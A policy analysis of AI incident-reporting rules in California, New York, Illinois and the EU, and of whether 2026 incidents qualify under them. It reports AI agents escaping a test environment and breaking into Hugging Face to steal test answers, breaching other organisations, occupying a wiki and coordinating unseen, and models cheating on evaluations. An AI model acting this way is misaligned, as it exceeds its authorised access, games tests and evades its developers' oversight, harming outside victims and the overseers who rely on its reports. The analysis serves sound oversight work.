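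The law requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved. The report doesn't have to name the model. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the European code must send regular updates and a final report. A company's first guess about a cause could therefore remain in California's records after its engineers have rejected it. Cal OES may be able to add questions to its form, since the law sets only a minimum, but it is less clear that a company would break the law by leaving them blank.

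Cal OES must review every report that a developer files through its online portal, but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Its annual figures could therefore rise just because staff had time to read more public submissions. The law also encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold. Analysts will need to separate these voluntary reports from the mandatory ones.

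According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, the portal also accepts summaries of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models, for example to write code or run experiments. Large developers must send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries describe what could go wrong, so they don't belong in a count of incidents, but they could help the state interpret that count. For example, two reported internal incidents would be less worrying if the company's internal use had grown tenfold over the previous year than if it had not grown.

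### When federal reporting can replace state reporting

SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to address catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to use the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as compliance with the state's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates state law.

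The federal standard need not require developers to report to California. If three of five large developers switched to it, Cal OES might stop receiving their reports, and the state's incident count could fall even though the models were no safer. Each company makes its own declaration and can revoke it, so the switches could happen in different years. Anyone using California's figures would need to know which companies had switched and when.

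The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Cal OES may therefore never receive reports of failures in military or intelligence use.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally a different kind of law from California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated amendments and signed them in March 2026. The amending bill, published by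 the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's, including near-identical sentences in the legislative findings. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for the contents of New York's reports as for California's.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same template and, like New York's law, takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws.

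The states differ more in their deadlines than in what they count as an incident. The New York details in the table come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the bill. The Illinois details come mainly from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
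| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | Determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

Suppose that on 12 March 2027 a developer's engineers find logs that give them good reason to believe a model deceived them in a dangerous way, and they confirm it on 20 March. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 15 March. Its report to California is due by 27 March if it "discovered" the incident when it formed the belief, or by 4 April if discovery means confirmation. A developer that has already told two states will probably tell the third at once. California may therefore receive faster reports in 2027 than in 2026 because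 of other states' laws, even if companies find and fix problems no faster.

The early deadlines also mean that some reports will turn out to be wrong. A company that reports on a reasonable belief may conclude a week later that no critical safety incident occurred. If one state removes such reports from its total and another doesn't, their figures will differ for the same events.

New York's new office can make rules, and PolicyRisk lists follow-up incident reports among the possible requirements. The office could use this power to collect the dates of discovery and repair that the basic form lacks, without new legislation. That would make New York's data the most useful of the three for judging whether companies are fixing failures faster.

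Illinois, unlike the other two states, could provide an outside check on whether companies report everything they should. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance with the law, including the reporting duty. An auditor with access to a company's internal logs might find an incident the company failed to report. The company must publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, but the state can request the full report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for audits, so the first year of Illinois reports will not have this check. Illinois also has stronger penalties than California, with up to $3 million for repeat violations.

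### Who falls outside all three laws

All three laws put the reporting duty on companies that train very large models. Developers of smaller models, companies that build AI agents on someone else's model, and people who run open models on home computers have no duty to report. The developer of an open frontier model must report critical safety incidents involving that model, but only after discovering them, and it usually cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

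*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the introduction to a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, says the gap is growing. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded ones were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm powered by a model below the threshold, none of the three states would require a developer to report it, even if people died.

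Matias and Zhang argue that the rules should depend on how autonomous a system is, where it is deployed and what tools it can use, and that reporting duties should cover the whole supply chain. Their summary mentions regular audits, so parts of it seem to describe the New York law before it was amended. But their criticism also applies to the final version, which kept the compute threshold.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can work out in advance whether the law will apply to it. Autonomy is harder to measure, and the same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. In SB 53, the legislature found that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, but the law also directs the Department of Technology to prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify.

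A fixed computing threshold makes trends hard to interpret because the models it covers change as the technology does. More companies will have to report if developers train ever larger models. But if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, dangerous models will drop out of the count. A fall in reports could therefore mean that failures had moved to models the states do not track.

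### The argument over a narrow definition

According to a later analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee, legislators narrowed SB 53 after it first went through the committee, to answer opponents' concerns. They limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, removed models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

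A narrow reporting duty puts little burden on companies, and an office that receives five reports a year can study each one. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the field still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. The libertarian think tank praises SB 53 for basing rules on demonstrated risks, and expects the law's reports and disclosures to give legislators the information they need to refine it. Companies may also apply narrow definitions more consistently, since they are more likely to agree on whether someone was injured than on whether a model behaved alarmingly.

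But reports can inform later laws only if companies file some. Very small counts are also weak evidence of trends. If critical safety incidents occurred independently at an average rate of one a year, and the rate then doubled, the second year's count would still have a 39% chance of being no higher than the first's. A doubling from an average of 100 incidents a year would be unmistakable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a different objection, that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The lack of checks matters more when the definition of an incident is narrow, because a state that normally receives no reports won't notice a missing one, as it would if it normally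 received dozens. *Trust but Verify*, which is broadly favourable to the law, also concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The case for widening the definition is stronger if the reports are meant to show a trend, but it depends on what legislators add. More categories like deception would produce more reports, but many of them would reflect how hard each company looks and how it interprets the law. It would be better to add events that don't require an injury and that people outside the company can also observe. For example, if a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may have its own records of the intrusion.

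### Proposals to widen the duty in 2026

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July without triggering the state's disclosure rules.

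OpenAI's proposal would drop the requirement that an incident involve an injury or a catastrophic risk, and the word "could" might bring in some near misses. But it might still exclude a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone, or one that sabotaged its own developer's systems. The request also focuses on monitoring, which would improve trend data only if companies had to report what they found. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian-language article about the request, reports that OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible protections that could become the basis of a national standard. If New York and Illinois adopted the same amendment on the same date as California, the three states' figures would remain comparable.

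Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September gave two state agencies, one of them Cal OES, until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that they were to advise on how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings. Such a requirement could cover escapes that harm no one outside the company, which OpenAI's wording might miss. The order did not itself change what companies must report.

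The recommendations followed on 18 November. Besides expanded incident reporting, the Governor of California listed compulsory independent testing, protocols for shutting models down and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. If those standards included incident reporting, developers below the compute threshold could also have to report, which would partly address Matias and Zhang's criticism. Independent testing might uncover failures that companies missed, so the number of reports could rise even if the definition of an incident stayed the same.

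These changes need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until a bill takes effect, companies must keep applying the 2025 definitions. If one took effect in mid-2027, California's figures for that year would combine incidents reported under two definitions, and only Cal OES would have the reports needed to separate them.

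## Which known incidents the definitions catch

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, took over a website, filed visa applications and sent the police a false tip. The companies, their victims and outside researchers have published enough detail to check eight of these incidents against the European and Californian definitions, and none clearly meets either one.

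### Eight incidents

The best-known incident is the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, which escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

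In September, independent security researchers reported that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had done harmless tasks there and collected public information. It could not confirm the researchers' other claims, according to Euractiv.

Outside researchers also found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to message one another, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes.

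Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company has since apologised for not sharing its early findings sooner.

In Google's case, a Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Anthropic has three cases. In one, a model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its records in the days after OpenAI's July announcement. Anthropic's other two cases are the 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website and the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

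| Incident | Meets the EU definition? | Meets California's definition? | Formal report to the AI Office or Cal OES? | Who first made it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Disputed | No, according to state officials | AI Office: yes. Cal OES: unknown | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | Unclear | Not clearly | AI Office: no, as of mid-September. Cal OES: unknown | Outside researchers |
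| OpenAI agents and the German-language wiki | Probably not | Not clearly | AI Office: sources conflict. Cal OES: unknown | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Unclear | Not clearly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini and three companies | Unclear | Not clearly | Unknown | Google, after a newspaper's enquiry |
| Anthropic model and three organisations | Unclear | Not clearly | Anthropic told the Commission; formal report unknown | Anthropic |
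| Anthropic model and the visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model and the false police tip | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown | Anthropic |

The California column relies on the state's view of the Hugging Face case and on Fischer and Presta's judgment that no breakout has clearly met the definition. Nothing published about the visa and police cases points to an injury or to a model deceiving its developer. The four "unclear" cases in the European column depend largely on whether a break-in counts as serious if no further harm follows, a question the Hugging Face case also raises.

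### How many would appear in the official figures

Only one of the eight incidents certainly led to a formal report to the AI Office in Brussels. OpenAI had filed none for RubyGems by mid-September, accounts conflict on whether one was filed for the wiki incident, and it is unknown whether the other five were reported. The AI Office could therefore hold reports on one to seven of these incidents. California may hold none, unless a company filed a report that the law did not require.

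Conflicting accounts of the German-language wiki incident show how hard it is for outsiders to confirm even a single report. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) gives the same account and dates the confirmation to 7 September. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Regnier referred publicly to "the incident report", and one possible explanation is that some journalists took this to mean a report on the wiki and others the earlier one on Hugging Face. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing a list of dates and incidents, but it has not done so.

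It is also unclear how much Anthropic has formally reported. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. That could mean a phone call, a meeting or a completed reporting form. If the AI Office later publishes a count, it will need to explain whether it includes such contacts.

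### Why the eight are not a random sample

These incidents cannot show what share of all AI failures the laws catch. They involve three American companies that journalists and researchers watch closely, and half of the incidents are OpenAI's. Developers missing from the table may have safer models, or they may search for incidents less and publish fewer of them.

At least four of the incidents became public because of someone outside the company. Hugging Face announced its own breach, researchers found the RubyGems and wiki cases, and a newspaper's question prompted Google's disclosure. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the target had been a small business with no security team, the incident might still be unknown, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't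 noticed, however the definition is worded.

The Hugging Face case also made people look for other incidents. The RubyGems and wiki incidents happened earlier but became public in September, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge in late summer, even though some of these failures were months old.

Nearly all of the eight incidents involve agents doing things online that their developers did not intend. The table has no cases of biased hiring tools or mistaken medical advice, although some such cases would meet the EU definition more easily than anything in it. An unfair rejection by software is less likely to make the news than an AI break-in, and the person rejected may never find out that it was unfair.

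### Hugging Face in California

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047.

Arnold and Llerena had already analyzed the definition in July. Three of its four categories require an injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused neither. The fourth, deception of the developer, covers only incidents that meet all three of its conditions.

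The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and the published facts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The incident more easily meets the condition that the behaviour must occur outside a test "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

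They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach did limited financial damage and hurt nobody, so it fell far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that the law is meant to address. But it could reasonably be argued that the breach qualifies, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. It remains uncertain whether the breach is strong evidence of a risk of harm on a far larger scale.

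The officials' view is defensible, but it requires a company to judge whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk increased before it knows if it has to report. An investigation might take months to establish this. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information. Under the officials' view, trend data could also show zero incidents for 2026 despite the year's most widely discussed AI break-in, which both the developer and the victim acknowledged.

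### Whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One dispute is over whether the reporting rules cover testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside them because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers whose models are already on the market, and the breach happened during an internal test that involved an unreleased model.

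Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released and available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. This is a strong reply for GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web notes that OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, so the company could argue that the released one did not cause the harm.

The exemption may not cover the unreleased model either. The news service MLex (2026) reports that the exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal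 certainty".

It would be odd for the exemption to cover a test that ended up on someone else's servers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its losses were the same whether or not OpenAI was selling the model. But the Commission has not yet taken a position, and a company that decides not to report a similar incident next year will have a reasonable legal argument.

The other dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta observe that the attack caused none of the four harms the Act lists. But the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. So OpenAI was expected to report the attack under the code, even if a court might have found that the Act did not require it.

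Fischer and Presta cite a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), to support their doubts about the definition. But in it, Bastians and Herbosch say that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future incidents may not be. The two articles are consistent if the incident fits the broader guidance but not the literal definition. Someone who knew the Lawfare article only from the citation could still easily think Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had nothing to report.

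OpenAI's decision to file doesn't settle whether the law required it to. Hennis quotes the Code of Practice as saying that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which lets a company report a doubtful case without conceding that the law required it. The breach was also already public by the time OpenAI acknowledged its role, so the company had little to gain from silence.

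The RubyGems case was different because OpenAI disputed that its agents had tried to exploit anything. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty to report narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported seems to be its most serious. That explanation is weaker if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident. Hennis finds the wiki incident hard to fit into any of the Act's four harms, so a company reading the duty narrowly would have had no reason to report it.

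Some of these events could also appear in other official records. HSF Kramer explains that under British and European data protection law, a personal data breach is reportable in the same way whether or not a human attacker was involved. A data protection authority might therefore know about an AI break-in that neither the AI Office nor Cal OES has on record.

### Questions from Brussels, but no formal investigation yet

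After the Hugging Face notification, the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, and Fischer and Presta also write that the AI Office "opened an investigation". That is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but a request for information is only a way to collect facts, and a company can receive one without being suspected of breaking the law. MLex reported in early September that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke in October of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring,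 but did not name any company.

In November, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The AI Office would not need to ask how many incidents there had been if it were confident that it had received a report for every one.

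On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open as early as that month. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The replies could also complicate the statistics. If OpenAI lists ten incidents in an answer to the AI Office, the office may have received a formal report on only one of them. It could count the other nine under the years when they happened, count them all under 2026 or leave them out. Each choice would produce a different trend, so the office would need to publish which one it made.

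### OpenAI's voluntary alternative

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways nobody intended. It said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks, which it published on 16 September. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework to speed up incident reporting, and says OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment in the same post. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* puts the number at six.

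A voluntary framework can cover events that the law misses. The Next Web notes that an incident like the wiki, with no theft and no demonstrable harm, has no obvious legal deadline for disclosure, and OpenAI has now committed to disclosing such events faster. If the company kept one definition for several years, its disclosures could become a more informative data series than California's, at least for OpenAI's models.

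But OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes, and nobody can fine it for leaving something out. Its figures would be comparable with Google's or Anthropic's only if those companies adopted the same rules. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A company facing that scrutiny may eventually disclose less, and the number of incidents it publishes would then fall without any improvement in its models.

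The framework could still help check official figures. If OpenAI publishes an incident that seems to meet California's definition and the state's next annual report lists no incidents, someone should ask why.

### Should the law cover near misses?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes extending the legal duty to report to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious cases, better ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, rules on which data developers must preserve, trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and follow-up to make sure that fixes happen.

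Extending the definitions to testing would bring in the most incidents from the table. The Hugging Face, Gemini and visa cases all happened during tests, as did Anthropic's break-ins. An explicit rule would remove the need to argue about the research exemption in Europe. In California, whose law already applies to models in internal use, adding near misses would matter more, because most of these events are excluded for not causing an injury.

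More reports would also make real changes easier to see, because chance distorts large counts proportionally less than small ones. With 400 near misses a year, chance would typically move the total by about 20, so a fall of 80 would stand out. This assumes that incidents are independent and that companies find the same share of them every year.

The second assumption is the weaker one. An injury usually comes to light eventually, but a near miss inside a company may leave only a few lines in a log. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins after searching a very large number of records, and a competitor that did not search might have had nothing to report.

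People will also disagree about what counts as a near miss. The RubyGems incident was probably one if the researchers are right, since a successful attack on a software registry could have affected many users, but if OpenAI is right, its agents did nothing remarkable. The 18,000 pointless posts on the wiki did little damage, but they showed that agents could coordinate for weeks without anyone stopping them. Whether this "easily could have" caused harm depends on what people think the agents might have done next.

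A duty to report every instance of bad behaviour in a test would make the Hugging Face breach hard to find among thousands of trivial entries. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation group METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The duty could also discourage testing, because a company that ran fewer or easier tests would have less to report.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which has at least four entries on the Hugging Face case, gives some idea of the noise a wide definition can produce. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, before OpenAI had acknowledged its role, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four other platforms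 at the end of July. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), which appeared in August, is mainly about the two-week pause in development that OpenAI ordered in response. Someone counting entries would count this one incident at least four times. An authority that receives reports directly from companies could avoid much of this duplication, but only if it gives each incident an identifier and attaches later reports to it.

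Arnold and Llerena also want a wider duty, and suggest several ways to reduce the burden on companies. Companies could report most events periodically, and combine or anonymise some of them, while only the most severe would need an immediate notice. If an early report would interfere with containing an incident, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reports by doing fewer tests. These proposals are sensible, but combined reports would be a problem for trend data unless they included the number of incidents and the date of each one.

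Hennis points out that the EU's AI Act never mentions near misses, but the Code of Practice mentions them three times. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and near misses can also require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. A company that does this properly must already keep some record of its near misses, so reporting an annual total would add little work. However, the totals would mean little until companies agreed on what to include.

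The case for GovAI's extension to testing and internal use is stronger than the case for a general duty to report near misses. A model that damages someone else's system does the same harm in a test as in a finished product, and the victim can often confirm what happened. For near misses, lawmakers could start with a narrower rule that requires a report whenever a model enters or alters an outside system without its developer's authorisation, whether or not anyone suffers harm. This rule would cover at least six of the eight incidents in the table and exclude cheating that stays inside a test.

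Any such change would still break the data series, so California should keep publishing a count under the 2025 definition alongside the wider one, even if the old count stays at zero for years.

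## What stays confidential and what will be published

A wider duty to report would give authorities more reports, but outsiders would still depend on what those authorities publish. In California, New York and Illinois, the public cannot request individual incident reports, and the state has to produce only an anonymised summary. The EU's AI Act makes the reports confidential too, and its articles on reporting and confidentiality don't require anyone to publish statistics.

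### California

Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the California Public Records Act does not apply to reports of critical safety incidents, companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, or reports from whistleblowing employees.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of recipients does not include outside researchers, journalists or other AI companies. Only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about a company's internal use of its models.

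From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since its last report. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law bars it from publishing. The statute doesn't require anything more specific, such as a total, a breakdown by type of incident or the number of companies that reported, so a few sentences saying that there were a small number of incidents might be enough.

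The statute also requires Cal OES to "produce" the report and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not use the word "publish". An earlier draft of SB 53 directed the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of all incident and whistleblower reports, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The change will probably matter little. The exemption from records requests does not mention the annual report, so anyone should be able to request a copy. The official listing, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, also has a column for a web link to each year's report.

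CalMatters (2025) expects that the report may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but notes that it will be anonymised. Readers will therefore not learn which models were involved or be able to follow one company from year to year, so they will not be able to distinguish a rise caused entirely by one careless developer from a rise across the industry.

### New York and Illinois

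The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has rules close to California's. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and stay exempt when the new office in the Department of Financial Services passes them to other parts of government. From January 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes it recommends to the law.

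New York's figures could still be more complete than California's. If New York accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, developers that choose the federal standard must send the office copies of their federal incident reports when they file them. California has no such rule, so its count could shrink when companies switch. MultiState also quotes a provision that lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so the department could make companies publish more without new legislation.

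The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a later deadline. Companies must report from January 2027, but the state's first summary is not due until 1 January 2029 and may cover two years. Unless the agency separates those years, the first Illinois figure will be about twice as high as it should be for comparison with later years.

Unlike the other states, Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary of their yearly outside audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, starting in 2028. Developers must also describe what kind of information they removed and why. It is uncertain how much these audits will reveal about incidents. The clause requiring them covers compliance with "this Section", which is about safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. But another clause refers to audits of incident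 reporting as if the Act required them. If the first clause sets the scope, an auditor would check whether the company follows its own procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but not whether it reported them to the state.

### The European Union

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, and criminal or administrative proceedings. Article 55 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) applies the same rules to information from providers of systemic-risk models.

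These rules do not prevent the Commission from publishing statistics. A count of incidents reveals no source code, and Commission spokespeople have already told journalists about reports that OpenAI did and did not file. But Article 73, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, does not require the Commission to tell the public how many incidents national authorities have notified it about, even though the draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) names public trust among the aims of reporting.

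In the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), companies commit to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports "as necessary", but the commitments do not mention public summaries of incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* identifies one other possible source of incident figures, a review of the reporting regime by the AI Board, which represents the member states.

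Under Article 78, when national authorities and the Commission exchange information in confidence, nobody may disclose it without first consulting the authority it came from. That authority has no veto, but publishing a table of incidents by country might require consulting 27 governments. The AI Office can publish figures on systemic-risk models more easily because companies send it those reports directly.

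Authorities must also delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Suppose a national authority closes a case in 2029 and deletes the file, and the Commission changes the meaning of "large scale" in 2031. Nobody could then recount the 2029 incidents under the new definition, and the series would have a permanent break. Authorities could avoid this by recording the basic facts of each incident in a standard form before they delete the rest. They could also argue that monitoring trends is one of the purposes for which they collect reports, but the Act does not settle that.

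### Five developers and three incidents

Removing names protects a company only if the remaining facts could describe several companies. That will often be true of high-risk systems in Europe, which have many providers. Anonymity is much harder to achieve for frontier models, because everyone in the field knows which companies train them and Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

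Suppose that five developers, A to E, are subject to California's law and that they report three incidents in a year. Cal OES has the following records. (The cause and the time to fix are not on the compulsory form, so assume that the companies volunteered them.)

| Developer | Kind of incident | Harm | Cause | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deception of the developer | None | Flawed training | 12 |
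| B | Loss of control | One person injured | Excessive permissions | 40 |
| A | Deception of the developer | None | Gap in monitoring | 95 |

A newspaper has already reported that one of B's agents injured a warehouse worker, but B has not explained what went wrong. Cal OES wants to publish as much as it can without revealing anything about a particular company. The law does not define "anonymized", so we assume the office has a simple rule against publishing any figure that describes fewer than three incidents.

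The total of three can be published, but a breakdown by kind cannot, because it would show two cases of deception and one loss of control. Anyone who had read the newspaper would recognise the single case as B's and learn that B itself had classified the accident as a loss of control. A lawyer for the injured worker would find that very useful. Publishing only the number of deception cases would not help, since readers could subtract it from the total.

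A breakdown by severity fails for the same reason, and it would also reveal the kind of incident. Under California's definition, an incident that injures nobody and destroys no property can only be deception, so if the office published that two incidents caused no harm, it would reveal that both were deception. Each of the three incidents has a different cause, so a table of causes would show one incident for each.

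Publishing the average time to fix would let Developer A work out its competitor's figure, even though the average covers all three incidents. An average of 49 days means the three repairs took 147 days in total. Developer A knows that its own took 12 and 95 days, which leaves exactly 40 for Developer B. Publishing the median would be worse, because the median is B's figure. The office could instead say that companies fixed all three incidents within 100 days, but next year's statement might use a different limit, and then readers could not tell whether repairs had become faster.

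| Possible figure | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | None |
| By kind | 2 deception, 1 loss of control | Exposes B |
| By severity | 2 without harm, 1 injury | Exposes B and reveals the kind |
| By cause | 1, 1 and 1 | Each figure describes one incident |
| Average time to fix | 49 days | A can calculate B's time |
| Median time to fix | 40 days | Is B's time |

Once confidential details are removed, only the total number of incidents is left. The total does not show how serious the incidents were or whether companies are fixing them faster, which is half of what trend data is supposed to measure. A total this small can also easily change by chance.

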